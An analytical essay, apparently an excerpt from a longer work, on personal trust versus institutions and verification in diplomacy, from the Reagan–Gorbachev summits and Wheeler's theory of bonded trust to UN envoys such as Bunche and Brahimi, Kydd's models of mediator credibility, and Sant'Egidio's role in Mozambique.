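Reagan wrote to Gorbachev on 11 March 1985, the day the Politburo elected him general secretary, and invited him to Washington. Their later letters, summarised in the National Security Archive's *To the Geneva Summit* (2005), soon turned to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme of research into defences, some of them in space, against nuclear missiles. Reagan saw it as a shield that would make nuclear weapons unnecessary, and wrote in April that he was struck that Gorbachev ascribed an offensive purpose to it. Gorbachev replied in June that American bases surrounded the Soviet Union, not the other way round, and that the programme would put attack weapons into space.

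At Geneva neither man persuaded the other. Reagan said the United States would never use SDI to launch a first strike, and proposed that whoever developed a working defence should share it. To Reagan's surprise, Gorbachev kept returning to space weapons, but he admitted that on a human level he could see why the idea had captured the president's imagination. The Archive's editors conclude that Gorbachev left believing SDI was Reagan's own conviction and grew out of a horror of nuclear war. Reagan came to believe that the Soviets genuinely feared weapons in space.

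Reagan and Gorbachev had each learned something about the other's motives, but Gorbachev's problem was only partly about Reagan's motives. Reagan had to leave office in January 1989, long before anyone could build a missile defense system, so even a sincere promise about its use would not have bound the people who controlled it.

### Reykjavik, 1986

Eduard Shevardnadze, the little-known politician whom Gorbachev had made foreign minister in 1985, carried the proposal for a second meeting to Washington in September 1986. George Shultz, the secretary of state, told him that Reagan would come if Moscow resolved the case of Nicholas Daniloff, an American it accused of spying, and responded to a list of dissidents. In *Notes from the Politburo Session*, Chernyaev (1986) quotes Gorbachev as saying "we have swallowed the list".

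In *The Reykjavik File*, Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) compare the American and Soviet transcripts of the summit and find no direct contradictions. The two leaders came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons, but could not agree on how far the United States could test missile defences in the meantime. Reagan repeated his offer to share the technology, and Gorbachev answered that the Americans would not even share milking machines. Reagan finally asked him to accept the American terms as a personal favour, and Gorbachev said it was a matter of principle. In the overnight talks between experts, the Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov had told Paul Nitze that the American proposal required "an exceptional level of trust" and that Moscow could not accept it.

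Gorbachev's remarks about Reagan in the eighteen days after Reykjavik are hard to reconcile. On the flight home he told his aides that the summit had made him more optimistic, and that Reagan was not entirely free to decide for himself. Two days later, according to the working notes of the Politburo (1986), he said success had been very close but accused Reagan of a "caveman outlook" and complained that Reagan could not look him in the eye when they parted. On 22 October, after Washington had expelled 55 Soviet diplomats, he told the Politburo (1986) that "Reagan appears as a liar" who could not control his own gang. Yet by 30 October, as Savranskaya and Blanton note, he had largely accepted Reagan's formula for further SDI research.

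The audience probably explains some of this. Gorbachev needed the Politburo's support, and its members expected him to speak harshly about a class enemy, so his comments on the plane may be closer to his private opinion. But growing trust in Reagan is a poor explanation for a concession that came eight days after Gorbachev called him a liar.

### Washington and Moscow

In October 1986 the Politburo insisted that Moscow would accept limits on intermediate-range missiles only as part of a package that also restricted SDI. Gorbachev dropped that condition in February 1987. According to the Center for History and New Media, he did so after Soviet scientists convinced him that SDI would not be a major threat. He also had an economic motive. After Reykjavik, he told the Politburo that the main benefit of an agreement would be better conditions for developing the Soviet economy.

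Shultz and Shevardnadze did much of the work between summits, though they did not always make progress. When they met in Vienna in November 1986, Shultz refused to discuss the new Soviet proposals on missile defence. By September 1987, according to Shultz's memoirs, Shevardnadze trusted him enough to tell him privately that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, months before Gorbachev announced a timetable. Shultz could not verify this at the time, so he had to judge whether Shevardnadze was honest and knew what his government intended. His judgment was correct, and the last Soviet troops left in February 1989.

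Reagan and Gorbachev made their warmest statements after the treaty. After returning from Washington in December 1987, Gorbachev told the Politburo that he had felt, perhaps for the first time, how much the "human factor" mattered in international politics. In Moscow the following spring, Reagan told reporters that his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to another era. Gorbachev's often-quoted line about a "spark of electric mutual trust" between them is a later recollection. Some of the trust that people later credited for the agreement may therefore have been a result of it.

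### How Wheeler thinks enemies come to trust

Leaders tend to explain away friendly gestures from a state they regard as an enemy. The usual remedy in international relations theory is a costly signal, a gesture that requires such a sacrifice that a hostile government would be unlikely to make it. In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), Wheeler objects that a signal is costly only if the leader receiving it sees it that way. He thinks a personal relationship has to come first. *Roundtable XI-4* (2019), in which Jervis, Stein and colleagues debate the theory with Wheeler, sets out its steps.

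1. A leader accepts that the other side may be acting out of fear, and that his own side's conduct may have caused that fear. Wheeler calls this security dilemma sensibility. A security dilemma arises when measures that one state takes for its defence frighten another into arming.
2. The leaders meet, and each picks up cues about the other's trustworthiness that seem too closely tied to character to be an act.
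3. They begin to see each other as human beings, and each comes to care about the other's security as well as his own. Wheeler calls this bonding, and it usually takes several meetings.
4. Each stops calculating the risk that the other will deceive him. In this state, which Wheeler calls trust as suspension, a leader can correctly interpret a peaceful move by the other's government.

Keren Yarhi-Milo, one of the reviewers, asks whether the cues in the second step are a condition of bonded trust or a result of it. Wheeler answers that the cues come first. Bonded trust later helps a leader interpret the other state's conduct, such as a troop withdrawal or a public visit.

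Geneva fits the first step well. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he had wanted to get a Soviet leader alone in a room and convince him that America had no designs on his country. The last step, bonded trust, is much harder to find in the records. Wheeler looks for two signs of it. The first is evidence that the leaders were bonding, including what they say about each other, but politicians can easily produce such evidence for an audience. The second is an absence of risk calculation between them, which historians can rarely observe. Gorbachev was plainly still calculating at Reykjavik, where he would not take Reagan's word about sharing SDI.

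### Impressions and their accuracy

Holmes offers a mechanism for the second step. In Ku and Mitzen's (2022) summary in *The Dark Matter of World Politics*, a person who watches another face to face simulates in his brain how he would behave in the other's position, and so can know what the other intends. Hall and Yarhi-Milo argue more cautiously in *The Personal Touch* that leaders rely heavily on their personal impressions of other leaders and treat them as credible indicators of sincerity. That could be true even if most such impressions were wrong.

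A good impression is stronger evidence of sincerity when fewer liars can make one. Suppose a leader thinks his counterpart is as likely to be lying as sincere. If 80 per cent of sincere leaders would impress him, but 60 per cent of liars would too, a good impression raises the probability of sincerity only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 57 per cent. If only 20 per cent of liars would impress him, the probability would rise to 80 per cent. Histories of successful summits are no help in estimating the share of liars who make a good impression, because they leave out the liars.

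In September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, flew to Germany to talk to Hitler about Czechoslovakia. He wrote to his sister afterwards that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face, but thought him "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". At Munich later that month, Hitler signed an agreement that gave him the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. He occupied Prague the following March. Chamberlain had read Hitler's face fairly well, but he was wrong to conclude that Hitler would keep his promise.

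Unfavourable impressions can mislead too. John F. Kennedy said that Nikita Khrushchev had "just beat the hell out of me" at their Vienna summit in 1961. Holmes and Wheeler (2019), in *Social bonding in diplomacy*, cite evidence that Khrushchev's dominance there encouraged him to put missiles in Cuba. If he expected Kennedy to tolerate them, he was wrong. Holmes and Wheeler use Vienna to show that leaders can understand each other's positions better without bonding. They propose that a positive bond requires physical presence, barriers to outsiders, a shared focus of attention and a shared mood.

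Judging a leader from a distance may be no safer than judging him in person. A week before Reykjavik, one of the National Security Council's senior Soviet experts predicted that Gorbachev would be coy and that Reagan would have to draw him out, but Gorbachev was already planning major concessions. A meeting gives leaders evidence that their staff may not have, but they must still weigh it against the other side's interests and past conduct.

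### Lahore and Kargil

Wheeler's second case is India and Pakistan, which had both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Their prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, did not bond at their first two formal meetings but did at the third, a private lunch during the United Nations General Assembly that September. In February 1999 Vajpayee travelled to Lahore, where he and Sharif signed a declaration on reducing the nuclear danger. Within months India discovered that Pakistani forces had crossed the line dividing Kashmir and seized heights around Kargil, and the two countries fought until July.

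In his reply in the roundtable by Jervis and colleagues, Wheeler blames the Pakistani army chief, Pervez Musharraf, for setting out to destroy the peace process. He argues that trustworthiness includes good intent, integrity and the capacity to deliver what one promises. Sharif lacked that capacity because he could not persuade his generals to trust Vajpayee. Although he was head of government, he was in much the same position as an envoy whose capital overrules him. Even if Vajpayee was right about Sharif's intentions, that would not have protected Kargil.

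### Leaders who never met, and leaders who did not bond

The third case is Barack Obama's approach to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in 2009. They never met, and no trust developed. This fits Wheeler's theory but is weak evidence for it, because the hostility that kept them apart could also explain the lack of trust. Er-Win Tan, reviewing *Trusting Enemies* in *Global Policy*, points out that governments often avoid meeting an enemy because they fear looking weak abroad and being accused of appeasement at home.

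Iran and six other governments nevertheless reached a nuclear agreement in 2015. John Kerry, the American secretary of state, spoke warmly of the mutual respect between him and Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif. Rapport between the ministers may have helped, but it did not bind the next president, Donald Trump, who withdrew from the agreement in 2018.

Bonded trust thus led to agreement in only one of Wheeler's own cases. Janice Gross Stein, another reviewer in the roundtable by Jervis and colleagues, finds this unsurprising because his conditions are "extraordinarily demanding", and she suspects that the theory may be elegant but largely irrelevant to international politics. She adds two cases of her own. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, disliked each other intensely, but Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in 1977 convinced most senior Israeli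 leaders that he wanted peace, and the treaty that followed has lasted. Trump and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, professed great confidence in each other in 2018, but their second summit, in Hanoi the next year, ended without a deal.

Wheeler replies that Begin himself did not take the visit as proof of peaceful intent, and that the two sides needed Jimmy Carter's mediation to make peace. That answers Stein's point about Begin, but she can still point to a durable peace between two leaders who never bonded. On Trump and Kim, Wheeler said in 2019 that it was too early to judge, and raised the possibility of "fake bonding", in which one or both leaders pretend to be friends to win concessions. Tan suspects that Kim was playing for time, and North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons.

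Wheeler also says that leaders need not choose between bonding and calculation. In his account, George H. W. Bush thought well of Gorbachev after their Malta summit in December 1989, but early in 1990 he doubted whether he could trust Gorbachev's assurance that there would be no violence in the Baltic republics. Allowing for both makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because it is consistent with both confidence and hedging.

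### What the states contributed

Both reviewers also object that Wheeler does not explain how trust between two leaders spreads to their armies, officials and publics. Wheeler accepts that the problem is unsolved. Ku and Mitzen argue that trust between states is "not merely an interpersonal thing". Everyone at a summit takes for granted that states exist, will go on existing and act through their leaders. Ku and Mitzen call this system trust. Without it, an agreement would be a favour between two politicians, and nobody would expect their successors to honour it.

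In the most famous scene at Geneva, Reagan led Gorbachev away from a tense session to talk by the fire in a boathouse. Wheeler traces the bonding between the two men to that conversation. Ku and Mitzen note that the head of the White House advance team had planned the fire, and that the reciprocal visits the leaders agreed on were already in the American plan before they reached the boathouse. The foreign ministers then signed an agreement on a stage in front of both countries' flags, while an auditorium of journalists watched.

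Ku and Mitzen concede that system trust is hard to detect except when it fails. Their best evidence is indirect and comes from opinion polls, in which fewer Americans expected a nuclear war as the summits went on. Their argument explains why Reagan's dealings with Gorbachev could commit two countries, but not why the two men reached agreement when earlier leaders had not, since system trust had existed under those leaders too.

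Reagan's departure from office showed how much of his relationship with Gorbachev was personal. His successor, Bush, had been vice-president throughout and had met Gorbachev in March 1985, when he and Shultz made a "mediocre" impression on him. Bush began his presidency with a long review of US policy toward the Soviet Union, and Gorbachev had to start again in winning over an American president. The INF Treaty stayed in force during this time.

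### Why the INF Treaty needed inspectors

The treaty required the two countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors from each side visited the other's bases, checked declared numbers and watched the missiles being destroyed. Americans also kept a permanent watch at the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory assembled a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. Americans could not tell from Gorbachev's sincerity which of the two was inside a closed railway wagon.

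At the signing ceremony Reagan quoted a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", and Gorbachev joked that Reagan repeated it at every meeting. In 1987 inspection helped to create trust, as well as making up for the lack of it as the proverb suggests. Soviet governments had long resisted foreign inspectors, but according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), most proposals for inspections even more intrusive than the treaty's now came from Moscow. *The INF Treaty and the Washington Summit* (2007) reports that Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador in Moscow, saw the change as a symbol of the new trust between the two countries. The change was good evidence because a government that planned to cheat would have had reason to keep inspectors out.

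In terms of Coleman's inequality, inspection reduced the loss from being deceived (L), and the Soviet offer of inspection raised the probability of good faith (P). Rapport could also raise P, and it may have made both leaders more willing to take the political risk of a treaty. But it could not reduce L, and it could not last as long as the arrangements had to. The treaty provided for thirteen years of inspections. Reagan left office less than eight months after they began, and Gorbachev left after three and a half years, when the Soviet Union ceased to exist in 1991. Inspections continued until 2001. The treaty lapsed in August 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile and withdrew.

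### Trust without rapport: the hotline

The direct communications link between Washington and Moscow required far less of its users than meeting face to face did. The two governments agreed to set it up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. It was a teleprinter line, not the red telephone of popular imagination. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages around the clock. Leaders could not hear or see each other, but written messages gave them time to draft and reduced the risk of an interpreter's mistake.

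The hotline's first serious use came during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, between President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who had never met. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. Johnson sent carrier aircraft to the scene and used the hotline to tell Kosygin why, in case Moscow thought the United States was entering the war. Kosygin needed to know that the message really came from the president, but he did not have to like Johnson or believe in his good will, because he could reason that Johnson had little to gain from a lie that Soviet ships in the area might expose.

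On 10 June Kosygin also used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The fighting stopped that day. Two weeks later the two men met for the first time, at Glassboro, New Jersey. They got on well enough, but Johnson could not persuade Kosygin to limit missile defences.

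## United Nations envoys: Ralph Bunche and Lakhdar Brahimi

Unlike Johnson and Kosygin, who could each order a fleet to move, a United Nations mediator has no forces to withdraw or missiles to destroy. He answers to the secretary-general and to a Security Council whose members often disagree, and he asks two adversaries to believe what he tells them about each other. If they believe him, it may be because they trust the UN or because they trust him personally. Ralph Bunche took over as mediator in the middle of a war, which changed the person but not the office. Lakhdar Brahimi mediated in the wars in Afghanistan and Syria with the same reputation but opposite results.

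### From Bernadotte to Bunche

In May 1948 the UN chose Count Folke Bernadotte of Sweden to mediate between the new state of Israel and its Arab neighbours. According to *Who Mediates Matters*, Rowland's 2021 dissertation on individual mediators, Bernadotte had rescued about 31,000 people from German concentration camps during the Second World War. That record did little to help him in Palestine. He obtained two truces, but he also suggested giving Jerusalem and the Negev desert to Transjordan, and the Jewish militant group Lehi considered him a pawn of the British and the Arabs. On 17 September Lehi gunmen killed him in Jerusalem. They also killed a French colonel, who was in the seat that Bernadotte's chief aide, Bunche, would have taken if he had not been half an hour late.

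Bunche, an American political scientist and former State Department official, became acting mediator. He had helped to write Bernadotte's proposals, so their views on Palestine overlapped. One of Bernadotte's assassins said years later that they had killed the wrong man, because Bunche "was the man with the ideas". According to American Heritage, Bunche had also drafted both reports of the UN committee on Palestine in 1947, the majority's for partition and the minority's for a federation.

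Between Bernadotte's mediation and Bunche's, the task and the war changed more than the mediator's opinions did. In November 1948 the Security Council called for an armistice, which would fix military lines and leave borders and refugees for later. By January Israeli offensives had pushed the Egyptian army back and surrounded some 3,000 of its soldiers at Faluja, so Egypt needed an armistice. Israel had heavy debts to the United States and feared that Britain might intervene. If Bernadotte had lived, he would also have found both governments readier to settle than in the summer.

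### Three-sided snooker and a UN draft

Bunche summoned Egypt and Israel to the Hôtel des Roses on Rhodes. The Egyptians at first refused to recognise the Israeli delegates, so he began with separate meetings about how the two sides would talk. In *Cablegram Dated 12 January 1949 from the Acting Mediator*, Bunche (1949) told the Security Council that he had discussed procedure and agenda with each delegation that day and would see each again the next morning, before their first joint meeting in the afternoon.

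Within a week Bunche and his staff had written a complete armistice agreement. JTA's *Draft of Armistice Pact Submitted by U.N. Mediator to Israel and Egypt* (1949) describes him taking the draft to the head of each delegation in turn. The two sides were then to trade suggestions in informal talks before a plenary session. Because the draft came from the UN, each side could amend it without appearing to accept the enemy's text. An Israeli participant told PBS that Bunche would meet the two sides separately, bring them very close to agreement on a point, and then put it "in his pocket" while he worked on the rest.

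The same participant remembered Bunche asking the Israelis to trust him because he understood the Jewish tragedy. They knew he was also telling the Egyptians that he sympathized with Arab nationalism, and it did not put them off. He could sincerely feel both. It would have been different if they had caught him giving the two delegations conflicting accounts of the same clause.

Before the negotiations began, Bunche brought the delegates together for drinks and three-sided games of snooker. The Israeli diplomat Shabtai Rosenne, whom Rowland quotes, thought the games were one of the keys to Bunche's success: "They showed us that the Egyptians were human like us". Rosenne is describing rapport between the Israelis and the Egyptians, with Bunche as the host. But Adel Arslan, a leading Syrian politician, dismissed Bunche in his diary as an American who followed his government's instructions.

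Bunche did use American power, though Arslan exaggerated. When Israel refused to compromise, he asked Washington to press it, and the United States offered Egypt economic incentives to keep negotiating. He solved other problems himself. Israel refused to let the Egyptians leave Faluja before an armistice was signed, so he arranged for food and medical supplies to pass through the lines, and he drew map after map of the Negev until both sides accepted one. Bunche announced the signing in the early hours of 24 February 1949. WNYC's *Ralph Bunche Announces Landmark 1949 Arab-Israeli General Armistice Agreement* (2012) notes that he had been confident enough to order commemorative pottery for the delegates beforehand.

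### What the armistices owed to Bunche

Historians disagree about Bunche's importance. Waage (2011) treats the outcome of the war as the immediate context of the talks, and her title, *The Winner Takes All*, reflects her view of the result. *Ralph Bunche and the 1949 armistice agreements revisited* (2019) argues that Bunche ran the talks objectively and skilfully and prevented a renewal of fighting that Israel would have won overwhelmingly. The two views are compatible, because Israel's victory largely settled the terms, but the two sides could still have gone back to war over Faluja.

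Israel's other armistices help show how much trust in Bunche mattered, because he was less involved in them. His deputy, Henri Vigier, chaired the talks with Lebanon and Syria at the frontier. King Abdullah of Jordan settled his main terms with Israeli envoys in secret at his palace, while the official delegations waited on Rhodes. All three countries signed by the end of July 1949, including Arslan's government, which evidently did not need to trust Bunche to do so. However, Egypt's earlier signature had made theirs easier, and Bunche had done the most work on that agreement.

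The Security Council ended the mediator's role in August 1949. The armistice lines mostly lasted until 1967 under commissions chaired by UN officers, so they did not depend on Bunche's presence. A separate UN commission tried in 1949 to turn the armistices into peace treaties and failed. This is weak evidence that Bunche was missed, because the commission had to deal with the borders and refugees that the armistices had left aside.

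### Brahimi in Afghanistan

Brahimi, a former foreign minister of Algeria, helped broker the 1989 agreement that led to the end of Lebanon's civil war. He became the UN's envoy for Afghanistan in 1997. The Taliban held most of the country and were still advancing against the Northern Alliance, and Pakistan and Iran backed opposite sides. After two years without progress, he gave up the assignment in frustration.

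The secretary-general, Kofi Annan, sent Brahimi back in October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September. By the time Brahimi opened talks near Bonn on 27 November, American bombing and Northern Alliance troops had driven the Taliban out of Kabul. Four Afghan groups attended, of which the Northern Alliance was the strongest. The Taliban did not take part. Brahimi kept the agenda short. The delegates had to agree on an interim government and a timetable for a permanent one, but could leave most other questions to later assemblies. On 5 December they signed an agreement that put Hamid Karzai at the head of an interim administration.

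Brahimi's patience and knowledge of the Afghan factions helped, but he had also had both in 1999. This time, one side had lost the war and the outside powers wanted the same thing. The American envoy, James Dobbins, worked alongside Iran's Javad Zarif, who on the last night persuaded the Northern Alliance to give up some of the ministries it was demanding. Brahimi later regretted that nobody had brought the Taliban into the settlement. They fought the settlement for most of the next twenty years and retook Kabul in 2021.

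### Syria and its four envoys

In August 2012 Brahimi became the joint envoy of the UN and the Arab League for Syria, where an uprising against President Bashar al-Assad had turned into a civil war. That October he arranged a truce for a religious holiday, but it broke down almost at once. In January 2013, after he publicly suggested that the Assad family had ruled long enough, the Syrian foreign ministry accused him of flagrant bias. A year later he brought the government and part of the opposition to Geneva, where the government wanted to discuss terrorism and the opposition wanted to discuss a transitional government. After two rounds of talks Brahimi apologised to the Syrian people, and he resigned in May 2014.

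Brahimi's reputation got him meetings with Assad, but it was not enough to make Assad negotiate his own removal. Russia and Iran supported the government, while the United States, Turkey and several Gulf states supported its opponents, so both sides still had alternatives to a deal.

The other three envoys for the same war had different backgrounds. Annan was a former secretary-general with a Nobel Peace Prize who had mediated a power-sharing agreement in Kenya in 2008. Staffan de Mistura was an Italian-Swedish official who had served in UN missions for decades. Geir Pedersen was a Norwegian diplomat who had been on Norway's team in the Oslo talks between Israel and the Palestinians.

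| Envoy | Period | Main result | End of the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kofi Annan | February to August 2012 | A brief ceasefire, and an outline for a transition that the outside powers approved | Resigned, blaming divisions in the Security Council |
| Lakhdar Brahimi | August 2012 to May 2014 | The first formal talks between the government and the opposition | Resigned after the talks failed |
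| Staffan de Mistura | July 2014 to late 2018 | Several rounds of talks, and preparations for a committee on the constitution | Left for personal reasons |
| Geir Pedersen | January 2019 to late 2025 | The committee met but produced no constitution | Announced his departure after Assad had fallen |

None of the four obtained a settlement, and a rebel offensive overthrew Assad in December 2024. That four capable men failed in turn suggests that the main obstacle was not the envoy. The comparison is limited, though, because conditions changed during the war. Annan dealt with a government that many people expected to fall, while De Mistura dealt with one that Russia's air force had intervened to save, and with rival negotiations run by Russia, Turkey and Iran. Each later envoy also inherited the disappointment left by his predecessor. And because all four failed, there is no difference in outcome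 that their characters could explain.

Afghanistan and Syria together show that a strong personal reputation is not enough to produce agreement, but they do not show that it is useless. The Bonn talks might have failed on the last night under a less respected envoy, though nobody can test this. The Security Council's permanent members also had to tolerate each envoy for Syria, which ruled out anyone whom Moscow or Washington strongly disliked. The Syrian talks were never led by a mediator whom one of the Syrian sides regarded as its own.

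### Why the parties may not believe a peacemaker

That last kind of mediator matters to an argument the political scientist Andrew Kydd makes in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003). Mediators often urge one side to make a concession by warning that the other side will fight otherwise. Kydd asks when the warned side should believe the mediator.

In his model two sides divide something worth 1. Side 1 already holds a share *s* and would rather keep it than fight. It knows its own cost of fighting but not side 2's, which could lie anywhere between 0 and *k*. Side 1 proposes a division, and side 2 accepts it or fights. If they fight, side 1 wins everything with probability *p*. The mediator has some information, possibly wrong, about whether side 2's cost is high or low, and tells side 1 something about that cost. War is costly for the mediator too. She may also care how much side 1 keeps, with a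 weight β that is zero if she is indifferent and positive if she favours side 1.

Suppose side 1 holds 60 per cent of a disputed territory and has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war. The harm from a war would be 0.3 for side 1, 0.3 for the mediator and somewhere between 0 and 0.4 for side 2. The mediator's information is right 60 per cent of the time. Without a mediator, side 1 does best by keeping 45 per cent of the territory and accepting a 12.5 per cent risk of war.

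Now suppose the mediator learns that side 2 is probably unwilling to fight, and that side 1 will believe whatever she says. If she tells the truth, side 1 becomes bolder and keeps 50 per cent, and given what she knows, the risk of war is 20 per cent. If she lies and says that side 2 will probably fight, side 1 keeps only about 42 per cent, and the risk falls to 3.3 per cent. A mediator who cares only about peace expects to lose 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 if she is honest and about 0.01 if she lies, so she lies. Side 1 can work this out too, so it ignores her warnings even when they are true.

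In this example, the mediator gains from being honest only if β is at least 0.78, so she must value side 1's share almost as much as side 1 does. If β is above 1.38, she favours side 1 so strongly that she would hide a real danger of war to stop it conceding anything. Kydd concludes that a mediator who counsels restraint is credible only if she is effectively on the side of the party she is advising.

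Kydd illustrates this with two warnings. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. He was right, but they did not believe him because they knew he favored Britain. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks with Slobodan Milošević, and Russians warned the Serbian leader to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. The warning was believable because it came from a friendly power, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which Russia was no longer aligned with Milošević and the threat of invasion mattered little.

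The example does not support Kydd's further claim that mediation in the model makes conflict less likely. If the mediator is honest, the risk of conflict is 20 per cent when her information indicates that side 2 is unwilling to fight and 5 per cent when it indicates that side 2 is willing. The two cases are equally likely, so the average risk is 12.5 per cent, the same as without a mediator. Kydd's formulas also give the same average risk with and without a mediator whenever side 1 makes a partial concession in all three situations. In these cases, honest advice helps side 1 judge its offer better but does not make war less likely.

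The model covers only one of a mediator's jobs, as Kydd says. Much of Bunche's work on Rhodes did not require the delegations to believe what he told them about each other. They could read his drafts and maps and judge for themselves whether to accept them.

### Vouching for an adversary

The second model concerns the other claim mediators often make, that the enemy can be trusted. In *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005), an early version of the article published the next year, two sides decide simultaneously whether to keep or break an agreement. Some types of player gain most when both sides keep it, while others gain most by cheating a partner who keeps it, and neither side knows which type it faces. The mediator knows something about how each side behaved in the past and speaks to each in private.

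Here, too, a mediator who wants only peace vouches for everyone, so neither side can rely on her word. Bias no longer helps, because a mediator who favours one side would encourage the other to trust that side regardless of the facts. In a single negotiation, she can be honest with both only if she would rather see no agreement than see either side cheat the other. She must therefore want a moderate settlement for its own sake and not fear war so much that she would lie to avoid it.

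The two models give seemingly opposite advice about bias because they concern different statements. A mediator who favors side 1 can credibly warn it that side 2 will fight, but she cannot credibly assure side 2 that side 1 will keep its promises. Theorists also define neutrality differently. In Kydd's 2003 model, an unbiased mediator does not care how the sides divide the territory, whereas other theorists call a mediator neutral if she prefers a division somewhere in the middle, and some of them find that such a mediator is credible.

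### Whether a reputation for honesty solves the problem

Kydd then lets the mediator work repeatedly. New parties hire her in each round until she vouches for someone who then cheats, after which nobody hires her again. The prospect of future work can now keep her honest. In the published version of the argument, Kydd (2006) writes that a desire to preserve such a reputation can overcome "a limited amount of bias or issue indifference".

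Reputation keeps an envoy honest only if the future work he can expect to lose by lying is worth more to him than what the lie gains. Suppose a lie is worth 5 units to him because it makes agreement likelier, but raises the chance that he loses all future work by 25 percentage points. He then does better by being honest only if that future work is worth more than 20 units to him. Kydd thinks Bill Clinton did not meet this condition at Camp David in 2000, because success between Israel and the Palestinians would have brought an enormous reward and he had little prospect of mediating anything so important again.

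A career-long reputation is therefore a weaker guarantee of honesty than it seems, because the incentive to stay honest comes from future work. Brahimi was 78 when he became the envoy for Syria and had few future assignments to lose, though he may well have been honest out of principle or concern for how people would remember him. The UN, however, expects to mediate again, and Kydd suggests that its long-term mediators, or diplomats from places such as the Scandinavian countries, might have the right incentive. In that case, much of the reputation belongs to the institution, which has to discipline its envoys to protect it.

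Reputation also deters some lies better than others. If a mediator vouches for a party that then cheats, everyone finds out. But if she falsely warns one side that the other will fight, and the first side gives way, the peace that follows seems to confirm her warning. She could tell that lie for decades without hurting her reputation. The punishment in Kydd's repeated model may also make an honest envoy too cautious to be useful, because she can avoid it by never vouching for anyone.

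### Do experienced mediators get more agreements?

Few statistical studies look at the individual mediator. *Mediating International Conflicts* (Bercovitch and Lee, 2003) uses data on mediations from 1945 to 1995 and includes perceptions of trust in the mediator among the factors that might explain when forceful tactics work. *Is There Method in the Madness of Mediation?* finds that the history of mediation always affects whether a dispute is resolved. Neither study isolates the effect of an envoy's own record.

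Rowland comes closer. Using the International Conflict Management dataset, which Jacob Bercovitch founded and which records mediation attempts from 1945 to 2003, she counts how often the lead mediator had mediated before. About 45 per cent had no previous experience. Her logistic regressions estimate how experience changes the probability of a ceasefire or settlement, controlling for factors such as the length of the conflict and the number of deaths. Mediators with one or two earlier mediations were about 7 percentage points more likely to succeed than novices, and those with three or four about 8 points. But in low-intensity conflicts, those with nine or more were about 15 points less likely to succeed than novices.

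Governments and organisations do not assign mediators at random, which is a likelier explanation for the drop after four mediations than a sudden loss of skill. Suppose a veteran raises the chance of success by 10 points in any conflict, from 50 to 60 per cent in easy ones and from 20 to 30 per cent in hard ones. If veterans get hard cases four times in five, they succeed 36 per cent of the time. If novices get easy cases four times in five, they succeed 44 per cent of the time, so the better mediators look worse. Rowland's controls remove some of this distortion, but nobody records everything that made a conflict look hopeless when the envoy was chosen. A few mediators who repeatedly returned to the same intractable dispute could also produce most of the drop.

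The opposite bias is also possible. Mediators who succeed are appointed again, so part of the advantage of having three or four earlier mediations may come from the selection of better mediators rather than from experience. Experience also differs from reputation, since a count of past missions gives Brahimi's failure in 1999 the same weight as his success in 2001.

The parties also influence the choice of envoy. Rowland found that some agree to mediation only once they know who will lead it, so some envoys start with people already willing to talk to them. In Cyprus, for example, the Turkish Cypriot leader, Ersin Tatar, accepted the former Colombian foreign minister María Ángela Holguín in 2024 as personal envoy of the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, but only for six months. In May 2025 Guterres brought her back with the agreement of both Cypriot leaders, who by then knew her. Tatar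 still refused formal negotiations unless the Greek Cypriots first accepted the sovereign equality of his side. That October Turkish Cypriot voters replaced him with Tufan Erhürman, who favoured a federation, and Holguín soon met both leaders again. Formal negotiations, which had broken down in 2017, had still not resumed at the end of 2025.

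## Sant'Egidio in Mozambique

Peace talks between the government of Mozambique and the rebels it had been fighting since the late 1970s opened in Rome in July 1990. The war killed hundreds of thousands of people. The hosts belonged to the Community of Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay movement based in a former convent and known for helping the city's poor. They had nothing comparable to the authority that a United Nations envoy has from the Security Council. The two sides signed a peace agreement on 4 October 1992.

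Frelimo, which ran the government, had fought Portugal for independence and then set up a one-party Marxist state. The rebel movement, Renamo, had grown with support from white-ruled Rhodesia and later from South Africa. Frelimo called the rebels bandits and refused to recognise them as a political force.

### A chain of acquaintance

Andrea Riccardi was still at school when he founded Sant'Egidio in 1968. Its first work, according to Seppälä's *Leverage in international mediation* (2017), was teaching poor children on the outskirts of Rome. The community became involved in Mozambique through its members' friendship with Jaime Gonçalves, a Mozambican priest they got to know in 1976 while he was studying in Rome. He became bishop of Beira the next year. When he returned to Rome for a synod, he told them how much pressure Frelimo was putting on the churches, which it associated with Portuguese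 rule.

According to Alex Vines, a British specialist on Renamo, Riccardi invited Gonçalves to a meeting in 1981 with Enrico Berlinguer, the leader of the Italian Communist Party. Berlinguer offered to use his moral authority and connections to persuade Frelimo to relax its restrictions. The Marxist government could listen to an Italian communist more readily than to a Catholic bishop. Berlinguer did for the community roughly what Hambros did for the Norwegian shipowner in Coleman's story, although he risked only his reputation.

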